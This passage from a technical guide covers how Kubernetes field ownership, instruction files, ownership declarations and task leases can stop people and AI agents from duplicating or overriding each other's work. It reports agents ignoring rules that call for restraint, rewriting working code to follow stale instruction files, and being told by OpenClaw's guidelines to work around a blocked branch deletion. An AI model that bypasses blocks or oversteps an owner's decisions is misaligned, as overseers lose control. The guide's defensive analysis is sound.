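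The server can split ownership of an object only where the object's definition allows it. Two managers can each own an entry in a Deployment's list of containers because the definition distinguishes entries by name. Other lists are atomic, which means one manager owns the whole list and replaces all of it with each change. In user-defined object types, every list is atomic unless the definition specifies otherwise.

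If a developer redefines an atomic group of settings so that different parties can own its parts, Kubernetes can't infer who should own each part. The previous manager still owns the group as a whole, but anyone can change the settings inside it without a conflict. A company that splits "backups" into "nightly copy" and "test restores" could have the same problem if it doesn't name an owner for each.

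### Passing a replica count from a person to an autoscaler

The replica count is the standard example of a field that changes hands. A person first applies a manifest for a web server with three replicas. The entry in the ownership record, shortened here to this one field, looks like this:

```
manager: kubectl
operation: Apply
fieldsV1:
  f:spec:
    f:replicas: {}
```

The braces are empty because the record contains no values. The presence of *f:replicas* is enough to show that kubectl manages the replica count.

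The person then turns on an autoscaler, a controller that adjusts the number of replicas to match the load. In the Kubernetes documentation's example, it runs between one and ten replicas and aims for 50% processor use. The person should now remove the replica count from the manifest, or applying it again will conflict with the autoscaler.

But the autoscaler does not become the count's manager until it first changes the number, which can take a while. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it ignores deviations of up to 10% from its target by default. If the processors are 48% busy, it keeps the three replicas, and the record still lists only kubectl.

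A temporary manager can bridge the gap. The table shows each step, assuming that the load later calls for five replicas.

| Step | Replicas | Managers on record |
|---|---|---|
| The person applies the manifest | 3 | kubectl |
| The person turns on the autoscaler, which has no reason to act yet | 3 | kubectl |
| The person applies a second manifest that contains only the count, under the name "handover-to-hpa" | 3 | kubectl and handover-to-hpa |
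| The person removes the count from the main manifest and applies it | 3 | handover-to-hpa |
| The load rises, and the autoscaler changes the count | 5 | kube-controller-manager |

The last name belongs to the program that runs the autoscaler and many other built-in controllers. Once the autoscaler changes the count, the temporary manager owns no fields, so Kubernetes deletes its entry. If the third step causes a conflict, the autoscaler already owns the field, and the person can skip the temporary manager.

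A simpler way is to leave the count in the manifest until the autoscaler has changed it. The person's next apply then fails with a conflict, which shows that the count is safe to remove.

If the person removes the count before anyone else manages it, the field has no manager, so the server resets it to its default of one, under the last rules in the earlier table. Two of the three web servers shut down, even if the site is busy. The autoscaler should detect the load and can add up to four pods every 15 seconds by default, but one server handles all the traffic until they are running. LearnKube produced the same reset by having both managers drop the field in turn.

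Leaving the replica count in the manifest causes trouble too, at least with client-side apply. LearnKube changed a count from three to five, as an autoscaler would, then applied the unchanged manifest again. The count fell back to three without a warning or an error. With a real autoscaler, the count would go up and down with every deployment.

Kubernetes can also keep listing a program as a field's owner after the program has stopped managing it. Datadog, a monitoring company, found that when a customer switched off its autoscaler, the autoscaler stayed listed as an owner of the replica count indefinitely. This caused problems for tools such as Helm, a popular installer for Kubernetes, that later tried to manage the count with server-side apply. The autoscaler had written the count with ordinary updates, so it couldn't give up the field by leaving it out of its next apply.

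### Who should force a change and who should stop

Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force their changes, even though its designers took care to detect conflicts. Google's *What is Server-side Apply?* (2021) gives similar advice and adds that each controller needs a unique manager name.

The Kubernetes blog post *Server Side Apply Is Great And You Should Be Using It* (2022) gives the reasoning. A typical controller changes only a few fields, and its developer can be fairly sure that no other controller needs them. The controller also can't do anything useful with a conflict. For example, an autoscaler can't determine whether somebody turned it on by mistake, and it has no convenient way to alert anyone.

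Deployment systems, which automatically copy manifests from a code repository into Kubernetes, are different because they can change anything. Suppose the repository specifies three replicas and the autoscaler has calculated ten. If the deployment system forced its value, it would undo the autoscaler's work with every deployment. It might also overwrite an engineer's manual emergency fix. Sometimes a manual change is a mistake that should be overwritten, but the deployment system has no way to distinguish the two. The post therefore recommends that such systems stop at a conflict and report it to a person, who can either force the original value or update the manifest to match the fix.

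Tool developers have interpreted this advice differently. Strimzi first applies its changes without force. If there is a conflict, it logs a warning with the other manager's name and then forces the change. In a demonstration from January 2026, someone replaced an annotation that Strimzi needs with the text "this-is-wrong" and added another annotation of their own. On its next check, Strimzi restored the annotation it needs and left the added one alone. The first proposal covered all of Strimzi's objects, but that proved too much work to do at once, so the first phase covered only five types. That phase was still off by default at the time of the demonstration.

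Kluctl, a deployment tool, decides field by field whether to overwrite a value. Its developer explains in Kubernetes' *Live and let live with Kluctl and Server Side Apply* that it leaves other programs' fields alone and warns the user, unless the user has told it to overwrite them. But it treats manual changes made with kubectl as temporary and overwrites them. An administrator who wants a change to last has to make it under another manager name, such as "admin-override".

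An AI agent told to "keep the server healthy" can change nearly anything, so it is much more like a deployment system than an autoscaler. By the blog post's reasoning, it should not force changes by default. The agent can also look up who manages a field and take that into account, which the post mentions only as future work for deployment systems. Kluctl's rule would be a poor choice for an agent on the small server, because the administrator made the most important decision there by hand, which was to keep the old database version.

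### What the ownership record cannot prevent

The ownership record does not affect permissions. To use server-side apply on an existing object, a party needs permission to patch it, and anyone with that permission can also force a change to another manager's field. They can also erase the whole ownership record by overwriting it with an empty entry, according to Kubernetes. The manager's name is just text that the sender supplies. The record therefore declares ownership and helps warn of conflicts, but it does not prevent a party with patch permission from changing a field.

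Only server-side apply can fail because of a field conflict. An ordinary update or patch never does. When LearnKube used an ordinary patch to raise a count managed by kubectl from three to five, the server accepted it and recorded the new manager. The autoscaler takes over the replica count in the same way. The previous manager can detect the change only by checking the record or getting a conflict on its next apply. Detecting it late is still better than using client-side apply, which would have overwritten the change.

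Forcing changes can also bring back the loops that the ownership record was meant to end. Strimzi's developers acknowledge that if another program forces the same field, ownership will pass back and forth between the two indefinitely. They expect this to be rare because programs should manage only their own fields. The log would at least include the other program's name, which makes the cause much easier to find.

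Some clashes don't involve a shared field. In the experiment with dollars and cents, for example, tracking field managers would not have detected a conflict, because each agent wrote only to its own file. The record also contains only the manager's name, the type of operation, the time and the fields, with no place for reasons. An agent could learn from it that the administrator had set the database version, but not that the website fails with a newer one.

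kubectl hides the record by default. The record can make up as much as 60% of an object's size, according to KEP-555. Many people still don't use server-side apply. Kubernetes' *KEP-3805* (2023) proposed making it the default in kubectl, but LearnKube reported in June 2026 that client-side apply was still the default. Helm has used server-side apply for new installations since version 4, released in November 2025, but keeps the old method for existing ones unless the user switches.

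### What carries over to people and AI agents

Kubernetes lets many parties read an object and several own it, but only one manage it. If more than one party tries to become the manager, the first valid claim wins. An administrator could usefully apply the same rules to each scheduled job on the small server.

The third law of controllers, "Don't share", would be harmful there. A ReplicaSet ignores pods that belong to another controller and starts its own pods until it has the target number. An agent that followed this rule would ignore the administrator's nightly backup and make another, which is how the duplicate work began. If the aim is for the company to have a backup, rather than for each party to have one, the agent should count the administrator's backup towards that aim and leave it alone.

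Adoption also needs more care. A ReplicaSet adopts anything that has the right label and no managing controller. On a server where nobody has kept ownership records, nearly everything would qualify, including timers the administrator still relies on. Kubernetes controllers mark what they create, so a missing record there usually means that no controller manages the object. A missing record means very little on the small server, so the agent should ask before taking over. The company also shouldn't copy the default deletion rule, because deleting everything a retired agent owned would remove the monthly restore test. Orphaning, which leaves the owned objects in place, is the better model, provided that somebody then takes ownership of them.

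Keeping the record with the thing it describes also helps. If the backup timer's file starts with a comment such as "owned by the administrator; ask before changing", any agent that opens the file will see it, even one that has never seen a separate list of owners. A lease expires unless its holder renews it, but this comment and a field manager's entry both remain after the owner stops working, so somebody has to remove them.

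The records are useful only if people and agents appear in them under different names. By default, kubectl records the manager as "kubectl", whoever is using it. If an administrator and an agent both use server-side apply through kubectl with this default, Kubernetes treats them as one manager, so the agent can change the administrator's values without a conflict. Worse, if the agent applies a manifest that omits the replica count, the server removes "kubectl" as the field's manager and, if nobody else manages the field, resets the count to one. Giving the agent its own manager name avoids both problems and takes one extra command-line option.

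The replica example also suggests a good rule for transferring work, which is that the new owner should take over before the old one gives up control. On the small server, the administrator keeps the old backup timer until the agent has made a backup and restored a copy of it, even though there are briefly two backups. A handover between a person and an agent must also include the reasons for past decisions and any unfinished work.

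Reporting a conflict before a change is made is the hardest part to reproduce in other systems. Kubernetes can do it because changes to objects pass through one API server, which can compare each request with the record of ownership. But some controllers act on things outside Kubernetes, such as by ordering more machines from a cloud provider. If somebody changes those machines through the provider's website, the API server can't detect a conflict because it never receives the request.

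The small server has no such central point. The administrator can edit the backup timer in any text editor, the agent can replace it with a shell command, and the web developer may be able to change it through the web host's control panel. The company could keep its settings in a shared repository and have a program reject changes that a file's owner hasn't approved. That would catch many conflicts in advance, but only for changes that go through the repository. It would also miss decisions not stored as settings, such as who tests the backups. For those, the agent depends on a written declaration that it reads before it acts.

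## Writing a declaration that an agent can follow

An ownership declaration is useless if the agent doesn't read it before acting. On the small server, the agent could learn who owns the backups from an instruction file, a code-owner file, a label on the backup timer or a registry of jobs. It is much more likely to see some of these than others.

### Where to put the declaration

An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md, that an agent detects when a session starts and keeps in its prompt throughout (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does the same with CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) gives estimates of how many open-source projects have such files, ranging from 5% of mature repositories to 21.7% of those that use agents.

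A code-owner file lists who is responsible for each path in a repository. GitHub requests a review from the listed owners for any change to their paths, and a project can require their approval. But this review happens only after the agent has done the work.

A label is a note on the thing itself, such as a comment at the top of the backup timer's file. GitHub's *Dependabot Manifest Generation* has a good example involving Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to the software a project relies on. Another GitHub tool needs some components to stay at a matching version, so it adds them to Dependabot's ignore list, which stops the bot from proposing updates to them. A comment beside the entry names the tool that manages it, explains to readers that the version has to match that tool, and ends with "do not bump".

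A registry is a list that the agent can query, such as a scheduler's list of its jobs.

| Place | Does the agent see it when it acts? | Who can edit it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Usually, because its software loads the file at the start | Anyone who can change the file, often including the agent | Work changes hands and nobody edits the file |
| Code-owner file | Only if it opens the file, or later, at review | Anyone who can change the repository, unless the project requires approval | Owners leave, or files move to a path that the list doesn't cover |
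| Label | When it opens the labelled file, but not when it creates a second job elsewhere | Anyone who can edit the labelled file | The owner leaves, or somebody copies the file along with its label |
| Registry | When it queries the registry | Whoever the program behind it allows | Somebody changes the system without going through the registry |

Agents seldom look for rules on their own. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents real issues to fix in open-source projects that have rules for AI contributions. When the relevant rule was in a file that does not load automatically, the agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs. Relying on a line such as "see OWNERS.txt" is therefore risky, and a short declaration should be in the instruction file itself.

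*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a small test of conflicting instructions, that models generally put project instruction files ahead of tool and skill descriptions. Labels are still worth adding for an agent that never loads the file, perhaps because somebody else set up that agent.

An agent can write the first version of its own instruction file, so it could also name itself the owner of the backups. It would be safer to give the agent read-only access to the declaration and let it propose changes for the people concerned to approve.

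### A model declaration for the small server

The declaration below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested it.

```
WHO OWNS WHAT ON THIS SERVER
Leave each domain to its owner. Report any entry that does not match the
server, and wait for the owner's answer before changing anything. Ask the
owner when the system denies you access; do not look for another way in.
```

NIGHTLY BACKUP
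Edge:        what to copy, when, and how long to keep it; the backup timer,
             its settings and everything in the backup folder
Owner:       administrator
Done by:     backup.timer, every night at 2 a.m.
Others may:  read the settings, the logs and the copies
Tell:        administrator, the same morning, about a missing backup
Emergency:   disk full, no answer in 30 minutes: pause the timer, delete nothing
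Review by:   1 June 2027

TEST RESTORES
Edge:        restoring one copy a month into the test folder and checking it
Owner:       agent
Done by:     restore-test.timer, first Monday of the month
Others may:  run extra tests
Tell:        administrator; failures the same morning, successes monthly
Emergency:   none; a test can wait
Review by:   1 June 2027

SCHEDULING
Edge:        when jobs run, including system timers, cron and agent sessions
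Owner:       administrator
Done by:     the existing timers
Others may:  list every job and propose changes
Tell:        administrator, before adding, moving or removing a job
Emergency:   a job is taking the website down: stop that run, keep its timer
Review by:   1 June 2027

SYSTEM UPDATES
Edge:        operating system packages, including the database; not the
             website's libraries
Owner:       administrator
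Done by:     updates.timer, every Sunday; it keeps the database at its old
             version because the website fails with the new one
Others may:  agent restarts the server, 4 to 5 a.m., after updates that need it
Tell:        administrator, the same day, about a failed update
Emergency:   attackers are using a flaw, no answer in 2 hours: install that
             fix only, and leave the database alone
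Review by:   1 June 2027

WEBSITE LIBRARIES
Edge:        library versions listed in the website's repository
Owner:       web developer
Done by:     Dependabot, which proposes updates every Monday
Others may:  agent repairs a proposed update that the developer assigns to it
Tell:        web developer, about any other outdated library
Emergency:   attackers are using a flaw: tell the administrator, who can take
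             the website offline
Review by:   1 June 2027
```

Each field prevents a different mistake.

| Missing field | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Domain | The agent looks for an entry on backups, finds none and assumes that nobody owns them |
| Edge | The agent deletes old copies to free disk space, thinking that only the backup job is off limits |
| Owner | The agent knows that a backup exists but not who can decide to change it |
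| Mechanism doing the work | The agent doesn't know about the timer and adds a second job |
| What others may do | The agent avoids even the logs, so it never notices that the backup failed |
| Whom to tell | The agent finds a failed backup and records it where nobody looks |
| Emergency exception | The disk fills up while the agent waits, or the agent invents its own definition of an emergency |
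| Review date | The agent is still deferring to an administrator who left a year ago |

The wording of a rule also affects whether an agent follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of one rule in the instruction files for 86 coding tasks. The rule was to put a marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. The table shows how often the agent marked every such function in a session.

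| Agent software and model | Direct instruction | Instruction with a reason | "If you…" | "Never… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Conditional wording did worse than both a direct instruction and an instruction with a reason in all three combinations where style made a significant difference. The model declaration therefore uses direct instructions wherever possible and keeps most conditions in the emergency field. But Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, and their rule required agents to add something rather than leave something alone. Their "never" sentence was also a roundabout request for a comment, so it may be weak evidence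 for how agents would treat a plain "never create backup jobs".

Giving a reason helped one model and hurt another. I would still include the reason for the old database version, because an agent needs it in situations the entry doesn't cover.

### Declarations that projects already use

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines. In a copy of its *Repository Guidelines* (2026), the project's AGENTS.md as of 14 March, the developers tell agents not to edit files covered by security-focused code-owner rules unless a listed owner has asked for the change or is already reviewing it with them. The same update gave the security team ownership of sensitive paths. The instruction doesn't list those paths, so an agent has to open the code-owner file to find them.

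A later copy, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.MD*, instead lets agents do maintenance, restructure code and write tests in files that have code owners. Larger changes to behaviour, and changes that affect security or ownership, first need a request or review from a listed owner. This is more useful to an agent than a ban on editing, because the agent can fix a broken test without waiting for anybody.

The March guidelines also cover work that a program already does. When an issue matches one of a list of reasons for closing it, the agent applies a label, and an automated workflow posts the comment and closes the issue. The developers tell agents not to do these last two steps by hand, and explain that the workflow keeps the wording consistent and the records searchable. In another entry, they tell agents not to edit the generated Chinese documentation unless the user asks, and name a person to contact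 if the translation process is slow, "instead of hacking around it". Together, the two entries contain most of the fields in the model declaration, though neither has a review date.

According to Willison (2026), the widely used database program SQLite reserves writing code for people, stating in its AGENTS.md that it does not accept code written by agents. Its human developers will look at a concise, well-written pull request as a proof of concept, then write the change themselves.

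### Scheduling: look for existing jobs first

An agent can duplicate even its own work if it can't check in one session what its other sessions will do. *How I Manage My Own Schedule* (2026) is a blog post written in the voice of an agent called Bob. Timers start Bob's sessions every 30 minutes to four hours, some for general work and others for jobs such as monitoring pull requests or answering email. During a general session, Bob had no way to tell that a monitoring session was due in ten minutes, so Bob could start a review that the monitoring session would also do.

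Bob now has a script that reads the timers. If a monitoring session is due within 30 minutes, the program that chooses tasks halves the score of any GitHub work. A very important review can still score highest, which seems sensible. The post doesn't report how much duplicate work this prevented.

A 30-minute window suits jobs that run all day, but an agent that starts work at noon would miss a backup due at 2 a.m. Before adding a job to the small server, the agent should instead:

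1. List the jobs in every scheduler, including system timers, each user's cron table, the web host's control panel and the agent's own scheduled sessions.
2. Search by what the jobs do. The backup may be in a script called "nightly", but it still writes to the backup folder.
3. Check when the job last ran and whether it succeeded.
4. Compare the job with the declaration. A working job needs nothing, a failed one needs a message to its owner, and one without an entry needs a question.
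5. Add a job only after the owner of scheduling agrees, with a label giving its owner and purpose.

OpenClaw goes further by enforcing in software who may manage a scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, people with the necessary access can edit jobs they own or created, and administrators can edit any job without becoming its owner. OpenClaw also logs each management request that an agent makes with administrator rights, including whether it succeeded.

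Some older jobs have no recorded owner. A repair command can fill in the creator if the stored identity proves who it was, but it doesn't infer the creator from where the job sends its results or from who is asking. Until the creator is recorded, only an administrator or a configured channel owner can edit the job through chat. The same caution should apply to the unlabelled timers on the small server, since the person who gets the backup reports may not be the one who decides what to back up.

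An administrator transfers an active job by choosing a new owner, but the old owner keeps the job until the new one accepts it. This avoids the misunderstanding in the two-car convoy, where neither driver heard the other agree.

If somebody deletes the owner's account, OpenClaw stops the job at its next scheduled run. That makes sense for a job that uses the owner's access to email or files, but not for the nightly backup, which should keep running while the company finds a new owner. OpenClaw's rules cover only the jobs it stores, so its list would not include a timer that the administrator created in the operating system.

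### Updates: leave the bot's work to the bot

Operating systems can already mark some of these decisions. On Debian or Ubuntu, for instance, the administrator can put a hold on the database package so that ordinary upgrades skip it. The agent then encounters the hold when it tries to upgrade the package. But a hold doesn't include a reason, and an agent with full permissions can remove it, so the decision still needs an entry in the declaration.

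The website's libraries are a separate domain because they have a different owner and are maintained through a different mechanism. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check a project's dependencies, the outside libraries it uses, and open pull requests to update them. An agent that upgrades an old library itself may duplicate a pull request that is already open.

Nobody seems to have counted how often coding agents duplicate the work of update bots. Ehsani and colleagues counted duplicates among rejected pull requests by agents, but not how many of them repeated a bot's work. The overlap could be large, because *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents. About a quarter of the changes in its full dataset, which also includes changes by people, were version updates.

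Closed pull requests from bots don't prove that work was duplicated either, because bots may have replaced many of them with newer proposals of their own. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers the code that sets up servers and networks, reports that 88.2% of bots' pull requests were upgrades. Of those that projects refused, 69.6% had been superseded by a newer version.

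An agent can also undo a decision without repeating any work. Many projects set a cooldown, which makes the bot wait some days before it proposes a new release, partly in case the release turns out to be faulty or malicious. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that cooldowns also batch updates, so maintainers have fewer pull requests to sort through. An agent that installs every new release immediately defeats both purposes. The same study cites earlier work in which projects merged only about a third of automated update requests. The agent should therefore check closed proposals as well as open ones, because the developer may have rejected the update on purpose.

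*YUL* (2026) points out that a bot runs on the repository on a schedule, so it detects an outdated library only after somebody has pushed it. An agent writing new code may choose an old version and start building on it immediately. It therefore makes sense for the agent to be responsible for choosing a current version when it adds a library, and for the bot to keep the library up to date from then on.

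The agent can also help when an update breaks the website. In GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), Dependabot changes the version and an agent repairs the code that no longer works. People can assign several agents to the same alert, and each opens its own draft pull request for comparison. This duplicate work does no harm because a person has asked for it and picks the result.

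Most updates don't need an agent. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) found that easily obtained signals available when the bot opens a pull request can help identify which updates need repair. On the small server, the simplest signal is whether the website's tests fail.

### Entries that no longer match the server

Instruction files go out of date easily. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after they were added. Xu and Wu also found that an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, had for 24 days contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

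A test of how agents handle outdated instruction files used 40 small projects whose files contradicted the existing code. For example, a file might call for printing messages when the code logged them. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. Of their 720 choices, 90.1% followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

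Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run.

For ownership, only the part about reporting is safe to copy. If the agent finds the backup timer switched off, it should not assume from the file that backups exist, or from the server that nobody is responsible for them. Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions. "Done by: backup.timer" is a description that the agent can check, while "leave each domain to its owner" is a rule that still applies when the description is wrong. This is why, under the model declaration, the agent must report a mismatch and wait.

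### How often agents follow instruction files

The largest study of real projects, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), found that agents followed instructions very unevenly. The researchers collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 changes that agents had made while those files applied. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote scripts to check whether each change followed them. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions this way.

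On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to (66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex). But they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never, with few in between.

These figures are rough, partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so their rate had to be either 0% or 100%. A researcher examined 94 of the scripts and found that only 67 correctly checked what they were supposed to. The method also relies on evidence in the changed files, and an agent that leaves the backups alone produces none.

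In a controlled test, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with many rules each and scored compliance with 256 different rules, mostly using another model as judge. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules. Compliance was 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that went against what the models would otherwise have done. Many ownership entries are probably rules of this kind, because an agent trying to keep a server healthy will tend to fix any problem it finds.

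The results from Yang and colleagues worry me most, because two of their four kinds of rule called for restraint. Some projects ban contributions from AI, and others require the agent to leave a critical step to a person. Without help, no agent complied with either kind of rule in any run. When the researchers copied the ban into the instruction file, one of the four agents refused in 3 of 30 runs, and the others never refused. When they told agents which critical-step rule they had broken and asked them to correct the violation, the agents did so in 3 of 37 runs.

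I don't think this means agents will ignore an ownership declaration. A ban on AI contributions requires the agent to give up the whole task its user asked for, whereas an ownership entry usually rules out only part of it. All five agents in Muku's small test stayed out of a file that belonged to another agent. But "leave this step to a person" is very close to what a declaration requires, and the results on it are poor, though they come from few runs and from models that already have successors. The company should test its own agent, for example by asking it to "make sure we have backups" and checking whether it leaves the timer alone.

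### A written request and an enforced rule

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration", and recommends a hook for anything the agent must not do. A hook is a small program that runs before an action and can block it, regardless of the model's output.

An author can easily overlook this difference because both kinds of rule look the same in the file. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Claude Code had a built-in control for only about 4–16% of them, depending on how exact a match had to be. A permission setting can enforce "never run npm publish" because the rule names a specific command, but "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgement about what counts as a secret. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) adds that the file's author gets no built-in confirmation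 that the agent followed a rule, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

The administrator of the small server can enforce parts of the declaration. Read-only access protects the backup folder, a hold that the agent has no permission to remove keeps the database at its old version, and GitHub can require the web developer's approval for a new library. But no simple setting can reliably prevent a second backup job or make the agent report a failed backup. A separate monitor could send an alert when a backup fails.

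If the company can't practically prevent changes, it can at least detect them. In *Declarative Change Propagation*, Cai (2026) keeps the intended settings of some scheduled jobs in one file, and a program compares them with the tracked job settings and documentation. The program flags mismatches but doesn't stop anyone from editing a live job directly. Cai exempts one-off reminders, since they would only clutter the list, and allows direct repairs in an emergency. On the small server, a similar daily check could find any timer missing from the declaration.

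Blocks and written instructions work best together. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents behind a filter attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, with or without a rules file, and the filter stopped them all. But when an agent is blocked, it learns only that one route is closed. In OpenClaw's March guidelines, the developers tell agents to delete a branch's underlying reference directly if a policy blocks the usual command for deleting the branch. An agent that treats refusals this way might also look for a way around a read-only backup folder, so the model declaration has a line about denied access at the top.

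## Claiming work and telling others about it

An ownership declaration can stay the same for a year, so it doesn't show who is working on what at a given moment. In the model declaration, the agent owns the test restores on the small server. If the company runs three sessions of that agent at once, all three could notice that June's test is due and start it. None of them would break a rule, because "Owner: agent" doesn't specify which session should do the work.

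A claim is a temporary declaration that one party is working on something, usually a single task or file. It also lets a party work briefly in somebody else's domain. For example, an agent might claim the backup settings for half an hour, with the agreement of the administrator who owns them, to correct a wrong path. The administrator still owns the backups throughout and afterwards. Assigning scopes before work starts prevents many clashes, but claims suit repairs and other work that nobody could plan.

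### How a lease works

A lease is a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) presents grite, a tool that lets coding agents lease tasks. A 20-minute lease on June's test restore might go like this.

| Time | Event | Holder of the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Session A acquires the lease | A, until 9:20 |
| 9:05 | Session B asks for the lease and gets a refusal | A, until 9:20 |
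| 9:15 | A is still working and renews the lease | A, until 9:35 |
| 9:22 | A crashes | A, until 9:35 |
| 9:35 | The lease expires | Nobody |
| 9:36 | B acquires the lease | B, until 9:56 |
| 9:50 | B finishes the test and releases the lease | Nobody |

When a session asks for a lease, the software has to check that the task is free and record the new holder in a single operation. Otherwise two sessions could both find the task free and both claim it. grite keeps its records inside the code repository and has no central server, so two agents that haven't exchanged records yet could presumably both take the same lease. Sarkar has not yet tested grite with many separate copies of a repository.

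Without the expiry at 9:35, session B would be waiting for a session that no longer exists. An agent that is still running can also cause this problem. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, first let its agents coordinate as equals by claiming tasks in a shared file. The file used locks, claims that only one party can hold at a time, to stop two agents from taking the same task. According to the company's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), agents held locks for too long or failed to release them.

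The best length for a lease depends on the work. A short lease may run out while its holder is still working, but a long one keeps others waiting if its holder crashes. A stalled agent may resume after its lease has expired, so it should check that it still holds the lease before each change. Session B should look at what session A left in the test folder before starting.

Ownership of a domain shouldn't expire like this. If the administrator goes on holiday for two weeks, the backups should not become available to the first agent that asks for them.

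### Why locks alone leave duplicates

Sarkar compared three arrangements for agents that choose tasks from a shared pool:

- **No coordination:** agents pick tasks freely.
- **Locks only:** an agent has to acquire a lease on a task before working on it.
- **Locks and a shared record:** agents also check which tasks are finished, and skip those.

The main measure was the duplicate-work rate:

duplicate-work rate = completions of tasks that were already complete ÷ all completions

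The pool stayed the same size while the number of agents rose from 2 to 32, so competition for each task increased. These are the results with 32 agents. In a conflicting edit, one agent's value replaced a different value set by another agent.

| Arrangement | Duplicate-work rate | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
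| Locks and a shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone prevented two thirds of the conflicting edits but left most of the duplicates. A sequence with two agents shows why:

1. Agent A leases June's test restore. Agent B asks for the same lease, gets a refusal and works on something else.
2. A finishes the test and releases the lease.
3. B asks again. Nobody holds the lease now, so B gets it.
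4. With locks only, B has no way to know that A has finished the test, and runs it again. With a shared record, B finds June's test marked as finished and picks another task.

A lock only stops two agents from doing a task at the same time. In a separate run with heavy competition, agents repeated finished tasks 180 times with locks only, 36 times with no coordination and never with both locks and a record. These are raw counts, so they don't show whether the rate of duplicates also rose with locks.

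The agents in this study were simple simulated programs that followed fixed rules, and their tasks were abstract units of work instead of real files. The simulated agents always checked the record and always accepted a refusal, so a rate of zero was close to inevitable. A real agent can ignore a lease in grite, and Sarkar has not measured what happens when some agents do. Real agents will therefore produce different percentages, but the sequence above applies to any agent that checks only whether a task is free. Sarkar also built grite, as the paper acknowledges.

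Some of this duplicate work doesn't appear in a project's history. An agent that abandons a duplicate never opens a pull request for it, and a refused claim never becomes a change to the code. Ehsani and colleagues counted duplicates among rejected pull requests, so their count would have missed both.

A company can also lose claims because of how it stores them. Sarkar considered two agents that each change the title of the same task and add a different label. grite keeps both labels, but a tracker that saves the whole record each time keeps only one agent's version and silently loses the other's label. A claim can disappear the same way if three sessions on the small server list their claims in one text file and each saves the whole file. Giving each claim its own file avoids this.

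### Claims that the software can refuse

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) tested claims with real language models. The agents write in one shared workspace, where software merges simultaneous edits character by character. They have tools to claim a file, release it, check who holds which files, and post and read messages. They are instructed to check the current claims, claim each file before creating it, choose a different file if a claim is refused, look for updates between subtasks, and announce when they have finished.

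Cho and Lee compared six arrangements on one task, building a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code in every arrangement and graded the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, design and coding by separate agents in sequence | 6 | 0.333 |
| Two agents in separate workspaces, combined at the end | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
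| Two agents in a shared workspace | 11 | 0.575 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace, with instructions to collaborate | 7 | 0.588 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace, with instructions and tools for claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

Two agents in separate workspaces did worse than one agent, because one agent's version of the main server file silently replaced the other's when their work was combined. Cho and Lee attribute the gain in the last row to claiming files, announcing progress and checking what others are doing. Adding the tools produced the largest improvement among the shared workspaces, but with so few runs, that improvement could be due to chance. The difference between the full system and the separate workspaces is much more certain.

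Pairs with the full system also gave up less often. Over four tasks and three models, a single agent stopped after writing a minimal file or two in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 runs for pairs. Adding more agents didn't help further, and the average score on the ledger fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

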